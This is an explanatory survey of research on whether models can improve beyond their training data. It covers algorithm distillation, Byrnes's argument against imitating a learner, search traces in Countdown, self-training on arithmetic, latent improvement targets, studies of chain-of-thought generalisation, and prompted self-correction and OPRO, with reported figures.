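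In the most revealing comparison, algorithm distillation and Q-learning both trained on only the first third of each history. Algorithm distillation never scored above 0.4, while the simplest Q-learning method scored 0.63 on the largest of the smaller Key-to-Door datasets. If the algorithm distillation model had learned a general way of improving, it might have kept improving past the point where its training histories stopped. It did not reach expert level, though the scores don't show whether it passed the best play in those histories.

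Tarasov and colleagues also shuffled the episodes, which removes the improvement that algorithm distillation relies on. Q-learning methods did better than imitation in all but one case. When the researchers sorted the shuffled episodes by score, much as BONET does, the best Q-learning methods still did better in Key-to-Door. Adding return labels to algorithm distillation, as in a Decision Transformer, did not help. The researchers suggest that asking for a high score from the start discourages the exploration that the student needs in its first episodes.

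### Byrnes's argument against imitating a learner

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that experiments like these cannot lead to the kind of learning that matters most. Suppose a transformer is trained on the record of a deep Q-network learning Atari Breakout from scratch over a million steps. Its weights are then frozen, and it has to carry on as the Q-network would have. Byrnes expects it to copy the play it was trained on, perhaps including some improvement from one attempt to the next. He does not expect it to keep improving for another ten million steps and discover strategies that the Q-network had not yet found.

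Byrnes argues that training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform, and settles on the one that best fits the data. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. Each change to the Q-network's weights builds on earlier ones. Byrnes accepts that a frozen transformer might imitate a few of these changes in its activations, but not that it could imitate millions.

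Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that has never seen the subject gets a textbook on it, and Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on what it reads. Each concept depends on earlier ones, so a reader must understand matrices and how to multiply them before understanding eigenvectors. Weeks of study change a person's brain, so a sentence that made no sense at first becomes clear later. The frozen model has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the whole chain of concepts.

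One commenter replied that written notes remove this limit, because later forward passes can build on them. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and use it as a starting point for the next concept. Its stored activations for the explanation would then do the job of updated weights.

Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook, and that if the model can't understand the real textbook's clear explanations in one forward pass, it won't understand its own either. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. The commenter thought such a text might exist for a near-future model, particularly if RL had trained the model to write explanations suited to itself, but agreed that current models are bad at this and was unsure whether pretraining would ever produce the ability. The commenter's reply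 therefore defends written notes more than imitation.

The theorems on written steps show that a transformer with enough steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including training another network. Byrnes does not deny this, but he considers it irrelevant in practice. If a Q-network has a million weights and all of them change in each of a million updates, writing even one token per change would take a trillion tokens. Neither the theorems nor an untested thought experiment settles whether a model can learn a much shorter method, in which a few pages of notes replace most of those changes.

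Other readers thought Byrnes had found a weakness of transformers, not of imitation. A network with a large memory that it updates at every step could in principle store another learner's weights there. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but doubted that training would find such a solution, or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute. The compressed memory of Ma and colleagues is a small step towards such a memory. Another reader suggested that a model could learn something in context and then fine-tune on its own outputs to store the new knowledge in its weights. Byrnes regards this as outside his argument, because the learning would come from the program that collects the data and updates the weights, not from a frozen imitator. If it worked, it would still count as progress without explicit RL in the sense used here.

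Algorithm distillation shows that a frozen imitator can learn from trial and error, which disproves a strong version of Byrnes's claim. The students found hidden goals in tasks they had never seen, and the bandit student adapted when the good arms changed. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB over 50 choices, and it kept learning up to the hundredth choice, twice as long as any run in its training data.

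UCB is an easy case, however. With ten arms, everything it has learned fits into 20 numbers, the number of tries and the average payout for each arm. A model can work these out from its context whenever it needs them. In Dark Room, the agent needs to remember only one square. Two to four episodes of context were enough, which suggests that the student does not reproduce the long process by which its source learned. That process took 2,000 episodes in the single-copy experiment. The student either had already learned in training what the source stored in its weights over those episodes, or could learn it from a few attempts.

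Byrnes compares this to watching a friend try a video game level 20 times and then beating it yourself in two attempts. You have learned how to beat the level, which is different from learning how to learn. He proposed a test: stop the training histories well before the source agent has finished learning, and see whether the student keeps improving past the best play in its data, as the source would have done. A commenter offered a 2023 paper on general-purpose in-context agents as an example of such improvement, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes pointed out that its student had probably trained on later, better play than the graph showed. Tarasov and colleagues' experiment with the first third of each history comes closest to the test, and its result supports Byrnes's view. The experiment used small worlds and models that did not write anything down, so it leaves open whether a language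 model that can explain its mistakes in words would do better.

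## Training on search and on self-made solutions, in puzzles and arithmetic

The students in the gridworld experiments wrote nothing down, so their training data recorded improvements in play but not the reasons for them. In puzzles and arithmetic, a program can generate as many problems as a study needs and write out every step of an attempt, including mistakes. Researchers have used these tasks to train models on records of search and on the models' own solutions to steadily harder problems. They have also used them to find where a model's written reasoning fails and to test whether the content of the steps matters.

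### Search with the dead ends left in

Countdown is a game in which the player combines a few numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With four numbers there are six pairs to start from and four operations for each, which makes 24 possible first moves. There are then up to 12 second moves and 4 last moves, or at most 1,152 sequences. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, print a short search for 25 from the numbers 56, 58, 15 and 8:

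1. 58 − 56 = 2, which leaves 15, 8 and 2.
2. 8 × 2 = 16, which leaves 15 and 16. But 15 + 16 = 31 and 16 − 15 = 1, so this is a dead end.
3. Back to 15, 8 and 2. 15 × 2 = 30, which leaves 8 and 30. But 30 − 8 = 22 and 8 + 30 = 38, another dead end.
4. Back to 15, 8 and 2 again. 15 + 8 = 23, which leaves 2 and 23, and 2 + 23 = 25.

A clean solution keeps only three of these calculations: 58 − 56 = 2, 15 + 8 = 23 and 2 + 23 = 25. Most published worked solutions look like this.

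In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of record as training data. They generated 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers each and attempted them with 12 versions of hand-written solvers. Some versions followed one sequence of moves to its end before trying another, while others extended several side by side, and all used rough rules to skip unpromising moves. These rules kept the traces short enough for the model to process but made the solvers miss some solutions, so only 57% of the traces reached the target. The researchers then trained one transformer from scratch on these traces, including the failures, and another on a clean solution to every problem.

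The model trained on messy search solved 51.27% of new problems, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, although the clean data contained nearly twice as many correct answers. This is grade 1 evidence, because the traces were neither filtered by score nor produced by an RL agent. The result also fits the theory of compounding errors, in which an imitator does much better when it can recover from its mistakes. In Countdown, a model that has learned to go back can recover from a wrong move with only some extra text.

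The comparison favours the search model in one respect, because a search trace can try many combinations before it hits the target, while the clean model commits to a single one. A fairer test would let the clean model answer several times and check each answer, which takes only simple arithmetic in Countdown. Moon and colleagues found a bug in the original code that produced faulty clean solutions when an input number appeared twice. If the inputs were drawn evenly from 1 to 99, the bug would affect about 6% of problems, too few to explain the gap.

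The search model did slightly worse than the average of the solvers it imitated. Its task was harder because it had to do its own arithmetic, which the computer does for a solver, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace. It did not simply copy one solver, because the overlap between the positions it visited and those visited by any given solver ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would mean identical searches.

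Gandhi and colleagues next trained the model on its own correct solutions. They sampled traces on the training problems, kept 100,000 that reached the target, fine-tuned on them and repeated this until it stopped helping. Three rounds of this grade 2 method added about 5 percentage points. An explicit RL method that rewarded short, correct searches added about 6. Moon and colleagues later gained about 10 points with a better-tuned RL method on the same data and architecture, so the first two results were close partly because the earlier RL method was weak.

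After this extra training, the models solved about 36% of a sample of problems that the solver originally assigned to them had failed to solve, though one of the other 11 solvers might have succeeded. Stronger evidence that the models surpassed the solvers they imitated is that they solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 could solve. They may not have needed a cleverer strategy, because each solver skips parts of the search by a fixed rule, and a model that departs from the rule will sometimes find a solution in a part the solvers skipped.

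### Hints from the right answer

Moon and colleagues asked whether known solutions could improve the model's own searches. When they gave the search model the correct first move, it completed 73% of the training problems, and with two correct moves it completed 92%. But each added hint made the resulting traces less likely under the model, as measured by its loss, and fine-tuning on very unlikely text may damage what the model already does well.

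They solved this by hiding the hints inside failed searches. In one failed attempt to make 26 from 84, 2, 14 and 15, they replaced the dead-end move 84 ÷ 2 = 42 with the correct move 14 + 15 = 29, deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there. If the model still failed, they inserted the next correct move in the same way. The finished trace reads like an ordinary search that happened to find the correct moves after trying some wrong ones.

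Fine-tuning on the successful traces raised accuracy by about 13 points over the base model and 7 points over ordinary self-training. This at least matched RL applied directly to the base model, which reached 65% to 66%. Applying RL to the hinted model raised accuracy to about 75% on familiar targets and 73% on new ones, whereas a round of ordinary self-training before RL gave no further gain. Rewarding an RL model for reaching the same intermediate moves added less than one point, so in this case the known solutions helped more as edited text than as a reward.

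The method needs a solution to every training problem, so hints are not available for problems that nobody has solved. Countdown is also a narrow test, and most of the evidence on whether its search traces help large models with mathematics comes from comparisons with RL.

### Teaching a model to add longer numbers

In Countdown the problems stayed the same size, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* uses written steps to reach longer and longer problems. Its method, SECToR, depends on the difference between fast and slow addition. In fast addition the model writes the answer at once. In slow addition it adds the last digits, removes them, and continues with the smaller sum that remains. For 141 + 123, it adds 1 and 3 to get the last digit, 4, and goes on to 14 + 12. Only slow addition generalises well to numbers with an extra digit.

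The training starts with correct examples of both kinds, for numbers of up to six digits. From then on, the model makes its own data in a loop:

1. Take sums one digit longer than any so far, and solve them with written steps.
2. Keep the answers that pass certain consistency checks.
3. Train the model to give these answers directly, without steps, and to write the slow steps for numbers of this length.
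4. Add another digit and start again.

The paper is named after the first step, in which written reasoning turns the current model into a better one. Training then teaches the model to give the better answers without the reasoning. The researchers compare this to AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which searched ahead to find better moves and then trained its network to play them without searching.

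In such a loop, mistakes from one round can become training data for the next, which the paper calls error avalanching. SECToR guards against this in two ways. First, when the model solves an eight-digit sum, it shortens the problem to seven digits and predicts the full answer by fast addition, then shortens it to six and predicts again, up to five times. The program keeps the majority answer. A mistake in the fourth shortening cannot affect the first three predictions. Second, the program has the model solve both a + b and b + a, and discards the problem if the answers differ.

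With these checks, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* reports that a model with 582 million parameters completed the loop up to 28 digits and failed to complete it at 29. The final model's accuracy without written steps was:

| Digits | 1–29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98–100% | 88% | 79% | 52% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

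Accumulated errors ended the run. The checks catch a mistake only if it makes two answers disagree, so they miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. The researchers suspect that a larger model or a stronger check would have taken the run further.

### From 16 digits to 100

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) got much further with a simpler loop. The model answers slightly harder problems than before, trains on its answers together with all the earlier data, then repeats the process with harder problems. For most tasks, the loop uses no separate slow method. The models had only 14 million parameters. Later rounds reused the initial correct examples, but the models generated all the new answers themselves.

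| Task | Correct examples at the start | Filter | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with the digits reversed | 1–16 digits | None | 100 digits, almost perfectly |
| Copying a string | 1–10 characters | None | Over 120 characters |
| Ordinary addition | 1–10 digits | Length | 70 digits, over 98% correct |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Length and voting | 9 × 9 digits, almost perfectly |
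| Shortest path in a maze | Up to 9 moves | Voting | 30 moves |

The abstract gives the range for addition as 10 to 100 digits, but in the detailed experiments the model went from 16 digits to 100 in the reversed format and from 10 to about 70 in the ordinary one. Reversal makes the task easier because the model writes the units first, so each digit depends only on the current pair of digits and one carry. In ordinary order, the first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the units.

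That difference determined whether a filter was necessary. Without one, training on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds. The researchers noticed that wrong answers to long problems tended to be too short, so they discarded any answer that was shorter than the longest in its batch by more than a set amount. This filter doesn't use correct answers, but it does rely on knowing that longer sums should have longer results.

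In multiplication, the model got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit products right after seven unfiltered rounds. The researchers then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the share of correct training data from 31% to 93.3%. In the mazes, where a program can easily check a path, a vote among three models worked about as well as the checker. The filtered runs are grade 2, and the unfiltered runs used no score to choose the data.

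The difficulty schedule mattered as much as the filter. Going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 digits worked badly, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time, by one digit. Models could take larger steps in later rounds, and a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of the 41 that the standard one would have needed. However, the researchers chose these larger steps by measuring accuracy on test problems with known answers, which someone using the method in practice might not have.

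They also injected errors to test how many the loop could tolerate. It kept working up to a threshold and then failed. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as dropping a digit near the end, did more harm than random answers. Later rounds tolerated more errors. The model kept repeating individual wrong answers from its training data, but it could treat them as exceptions and still add other numbers correctly.

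These experiments show that self-training can teach a model to apply a rule to problems much longer than any in the original data. The 16-digit sums in that data already contained the full rule for carrying. Multiplication required written steps. A model trained on answers alone could not solve even slightly longer problems, so self-training had nothing to build on. All the tasks have an obvious measure of difficulty and an endless supply of new problems. The researchers acknowledge that research mathematics and most practical work lack both.

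### Training each step on a better draft

In the loops above, improvement happens between rounds of training. Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to improve a draft within a single attempt, in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*. They start from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a very small network for grid puzzles that repeatedly runs the same few layers over its current answer and some working memory. Its reasoning is latent, meaning that it stays in the network's internal numbers and isn't written out as tokens a person could read.

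Ordinary TRM training compares the answer with the correct solution after every one of up to 16 rounds. The network is therefore asked for a perfect answer from the start and has to work out for itself what a useful half-finished answer looks like. The researchers' alternative, Deep Improvement Supervision, gives each round its own target. They take the correct grid, corrupt many of its cells for the first target, corrupt fewer for the next, and use the intact grid as the last of six. With y<sub>s</sub> as the target for round s and x as the puzzle, the loss is

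$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{s=1}^{6}\log P_\theta\left(y_s\mid x,\ \text{state after round } s-1\right)$$

This is an almost pure improvement sequence, and it is grade 1 because its targets come from known answers and it uses no reward or RL agent.

The main test was ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Each system had two attempts per puzzle:

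| Model | Training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million parameters | Ordinary | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 million parameters | Improving targets | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| 7 million parameters, reduced computation | Ordinary | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| 7 million parameters, reduced computation | Improving targets | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| 7 million parameters, best version | Ordinary | 40.4% | 3.3% |
| 7 million parameters, best version | Improving targets | 41.3% | 6.0% |

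The improving targets helped most when computation was scarce. With 18 passes through its layers, the network scored about the same as the original TRM did with 336. With plenty of computation, the advantage on ARC-AGI-1 shrank to less than a point. On a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard, the new method matched the old one's 69% with far fewer passes. On Sudoku it reached the same final score but learned more slowly, and Asadulaev and colleagues do not yet know why.

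One possible reason is that random corruption makes poor drafts. A person's half-finished Sudoku grid has the easy cells filled in, while a randomly corrupted one has gaps anywhere. The researchers suggest that a puzzle solver or a language model could supply more meaningful intermediate targets, but their main experiments used only corruption. The results show that targets that improve from round to round make learning more efficient. Because both training and testing used six rounds, the results don't show whether the network could keep improving a draft beyond that.

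### Written steps outside the training range

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how far beyond its training data a model still benefits from writing out steps. They trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem is a series of operations, and the model writes the string after every one.

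On the combinations in its training data, the model was right every time. The researchers then left one of the four possible pairs out of training, the one that moves the first letter to the end twice. The models had seen that operation both before and after a replacement, but they got only 0.01% of the new problems right. Their intermediate step was always correct, so the errors were in the final step. For APPLE, the correct steps are PPLEA and then PLEAP. According to the researchers, the models used the most similar pair they knew, which in this example would mean replacing the letters in the second step and writing CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

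Another test produced the opposite error. Models trained only on replacing and then moving were asked to do the operations in the other order, but they wrote the steps in the order they had been trained on. Every final answer was still right because the order doesn't affect the result, so checking only the answers would have missed the error.

Models had similar trouble when the length or format of a problem changed. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of operations failed on problems with a different number. Adding a single stray token to the question reduced accuracy more than deleting or replacing one did. The pattern held for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions of two larger pretrained models showed similar trends.

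Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "brittle mirage" that depends on closeness to the training data. They support this with a theorem that gives an upper limit on error, which grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, the distance takes its largest value and the limit exceeds the worst possible error. The theorem is therefore compatible with any result, including perfect generalisation, and the conclusion depends on the experiments.

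These results show a real weakness, but the training data were unusually narrow. Three pairs of operations give a model little evidence for the general rule over three separate habits, and strings of a fixed length don't show that length can vary. SECToR's model, which trained on a range of lengths, began to extend its slow addition to longer numbers after seeing one to four digits and was almost perfect at it after one to six. The gridworld students of Laskin and colleagues likewise needed many training tasks before they could adapt to new ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, because they already had the component skills and lacked only evidence about how to combine them.

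Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also dispute the idea that the data explain nearly everything. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), they trained 54 transformers from scratch on Countdown traces, varying the models' shape and how they encode position. An absolute encoding marks each token with its place in the sequence, so the same piece of search looks different when it comes later in a trace. A rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, which stays the same wherever that piece appears. Rotary models did better in 25 of 27 matched pairs. On a mixture of search styles that moved material to very different positions, one large model reached 54% with rotary encoding and 42% with absolute encoding.

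The study did not repeat the string experiments, so it qualifies their conclusion but does not overturn it. It also found that extra layers helped models with absolute encoding more than extra width did. Deeply nested problems seem to be difficult partly because the model has to track too many levels in one pass. When the researchers gave eight open-weight language models tool calls nested eight deep, accuracy was between 1% and 15%. Splitting the task into one level per call raised accuracy to between 43% and 99%. A model that fails on a long problem may already be able to do each part if something else divides the problem for it.

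### Traces from the wrong maze

Zhao and colleagues found that right answers can follow wrong steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether the steps in the training data need to be right at all. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the square with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps to the goal. Each trace records every square the algorithm considered, with these two numbers, and ends with the path. A program can therefore check every step a model writes, which nobody can do reliably for reasoning in ordinary English.

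The researchers trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on mazes with their own traces, and others on mazes with the correct path but a trace from a different maze, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. Models trained on the correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone. Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on kinds of maze that were not in the training data.

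The swapped traces cannot have taught the models to search by writing. A likelier explanation is that the extra tokens gave the network more places to compute before it chose a path, much as spaces between digits helped small models to multiply. This help is limited, because in the theorems on written steps the extra power comes from each step using the result of the one before, and a trace unrelated to the problem holds no such results. Working on many squares in parallel may suit a maze, but parallel work should not suit a running parity or the slow addition in SECToR, where each line contains the next sum to solve. In Countdown, the answer is part of the trace.

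So the experiment refutes the assumption that written steps must be meaningful to be useful, but it doesn't show that meaningful steps are useless. It also weakens the common argument that if a model improves after training on expert traces, the expert's reasoning must be responsible. The extra length may be responsible instead, and only a control with irrelevant traces of the same length can separate the two explanations. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly against calling such tokens "thoughts", partly because the name encourages people to treat the length of a trace as a measure of effort. In the maze experiments, trace length had little to do with how hard a maze was for the search algorithm.

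The results also give reason to doubt that imitation keeps reasoning readable, because models trained only on correct traces still wrote invalid ones before giving correct paths. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied RL that rewarded the final path, accuracy rose, but the traces became no more valid and in some cases became less so. Critics of RL had feared this effect, but the mismatch between steps and answers existed before RL began.

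## Asking a fixed model to reason and revise

The methods in the previous section all changed a model's weights. Without any training, a user can ask a model to write out its steps, ask it to revise its answer, or use more computation to choose among its possible outputs. The grade of evidence from these methods depends on how the model was trained. Results from a purely pretrained model are grade 1. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were trained with RLHF, so their results fall outside the grades and are weaker evidence about imitation.

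### From scratchpads to votes

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) traces research on written steps to "scratchpads", which a 2021 paper introduced as a place for a model to write intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) put a few solutions worked in ordinary English before the question, so that the model would answer in the same style. When the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, the model did no better than when they gave none, so the benefit of reasoning first did not come merely from reminding the model of relevant knowledge.

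Other researchers soon found that they could drop the examples and just add "let's think step by step". The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports that such a phrase raised one version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests PaLM 2-L, a purely pretrained model, on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The model scored 34.0% with no added phrase, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.8% with "Let's solve the problem". The last phrase doesn't mention steps, so much of the gain came from getting the model to start on a solution at all.

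Accuracy improves further with self-consistency, a voting method that samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. As with the chess players, voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of the samples share.

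Written steps help mostly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* covered over 100 papers and tested 14 models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, written steps made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

### What the request adds now

Models trained to reason write a chain of thought before they answer, so asking for one changes little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each model every question 25 times. "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by 2.9% and 3.1% compared with asking for a direct answer, but lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's by 3.3%. With the prompt, these three reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to answer. Models without built-in reasoning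 gained between 4.4% and 13.5% in average accuracy, but some became less consistent, and the share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got right on every try fell by 17.2%.

Many models write out their working even when told not to, so a small gain from asking for it doesn't mean that written steps have stopped mattering. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer. They either asked for the answer alone, or wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model at most 16 tokens later, which left no room for working. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved the score of their most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the first kind of direct answer and 16.0 points over the second.

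When asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions. If long replies do as well as a full chain of thought and short ones do no better than forced answers, comparing chain of thought with these replies would show only 21% of the 16-point gain, or 3.4 points, which is close to the 2.7 observed. In the same study, stronger open-weight models gained much more from written steps than weaker ones on these problems when the researchers forced the direct answer, but almost none of that difference appeared when they only asked for it.

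### Asking for a second draft

Prompted revision goes a step further and asks a model to improve what it has written. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model in three roles:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the draft and writes specific criticism of it.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and criticism in its prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to four times.

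If the drafts get better, the prompt becomes an improvement sequence. Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's score for replies in a conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and its score for writing sentences that include 20 to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. Averaged over three models, scores on the sentence task rose over three rounds from 29.0% to 40.3%, then 46.7%, then 49.7%, so each round added roughly half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, the score would level off at about 53%.

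Revision barely helped in mathematics. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5%.

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside signal of whether it was wrong. After two rounds of revision, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2. The models could not reliably judge their own reasoning, and GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

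Earlier studies had reported success because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. But replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options would reach about 88% after two rounds. When the correct answers were not used to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 41.8%.

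Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look useful. In the sentence task, Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When they moved the fuller instructions from the feedback stage into the first prompt, the first draft alone scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%. On GSM8K, having several copies of a model debate their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses, lower than the 88.2% from a plain vote over the same number of responses.

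In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same two faults across the literature. Some studies let the model see whether its answer was right. Others started from needlessly weak first attempts. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for first drafts, for instance, contained examples with the wrong labels. The survey found no major study in which prompted self-criticism worked on general tasks under fair conditions. It did work where checking is much easier than answering, as when a model can verify each item in a list separately. Outside tools such as code interpreters also helped, as did training a model on large amounts of data to correct itself.

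### Revision in newer models

Newer models do better, mainly on the kind of tasks identified in the survey. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several tasks, including SAT and BBEH. Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning problems, some of them multiple-choice.

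| Model | Task | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH, open answers | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% |

Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases on SAT and up to 13.25% on BBEH. The strongest model gained least, perhaps because it had little left to correct or had already corrected itself while reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over the same number of responses, so revision may not be the best use of the extra computation.

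A short formula explains much of the variation. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applied this accounting to 29 open-weight models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy rose 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. At the same two rates, a model that started at about 65% would break even, and one that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. A first score of 17.4% is very low for GSM8K, where the older Llama-2 had reached 62.0%, so this may be another case of a weak first attempt.

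Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K and in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones. A better model therefore has to be much better at detecting its own errors for revision to raise its accuracy.

### An improvement sequence in the prompt

In Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO (short for "optimization by prompting"), the model does not have to judge its own work. OPRO gives it a score for every past attempt. In the experiments on GSM8K, the attempts were short instructions to go with each question:

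1. The prompt lists up to 20 of the best instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, along with three sample problems.
2. The model writes eight new instructions that it hopes will score higher.
3. A second model, or another copy of the same one, solves training problems with each new instruction, and its accuracy becomes the score.
4. The new instructions and their scores join the record, and the process repeats.

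One run began with the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training problems. By step 6 the model had produced "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%, and by step 107 it had produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. The first six steps therefore brought almost all of the gain. The method also worked with the purely pretrained PaLM 2-L in both roles, and the best instruction from those runs, "Break this down.", scored 79.9% on test problems. This is grade 2 evidence, because scores determine which attempts are shown to the model.

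The record of past attempts was essential. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once without it, none beat the starting phrase. Listing the attempts from worst to best also gave better results than listing them from best to worst or in random order. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to imitate whatever is nearest the end of the prompt, which is where the best instructions then appear. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model inferred the direction of improvement and continued it.

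The evidence of extrapolation was clearer in a test where the model had to find the two numbers that define a line. After seeing the error shrink from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was likely to try (8, 4). That goes beyond the best attempt in the prompt, but the trend is very easy to see. The method failed on harder problems. GPT-4 found the shortest route through 10 points in all five problems, but it never did so with 50 points. Its 50-point routes were on average 11.0% longer than the shortest, slightly worse than those of a simple hand-written rule, and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer than the shortest. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports further limits when small models do the optimising. Better instructions for school mathematics probably matter less for current models, which reason without being asked.

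### Teaching a procedure in the prompt

A chain-of-thought prompt can also spell out a whole procedure. Stechly and colleagues tested whether the model learns the procedure or only copies the look of the examples. They used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the solver only has to start with the bottom block and add the others in turn.

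GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems with no examples and 59.3% with examples of the stacking procedure. But the examples showed stacks of only two or three blocks, and accuracy fell steeply as the test stacks grew towards 20. The same procedure works for every size, so a model that had learned it should have solved the taller stacks too. The figures do not clearly support Stechly and colleagues' further claim that only the narrowest prompts work. GPT-4 still solved 51.3% with a prompt for a general method that solves any Blocksworld problem, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general prompt than with the narrow one.

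GPT-4-Turbo also lost accuracy quickly when it had to join the last letters of longer lists of words or simplify longer sums. It did well only at tracking a coin through a series of flips, which is the parity problem in everyday words. Its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps, although the examples were much shorter.

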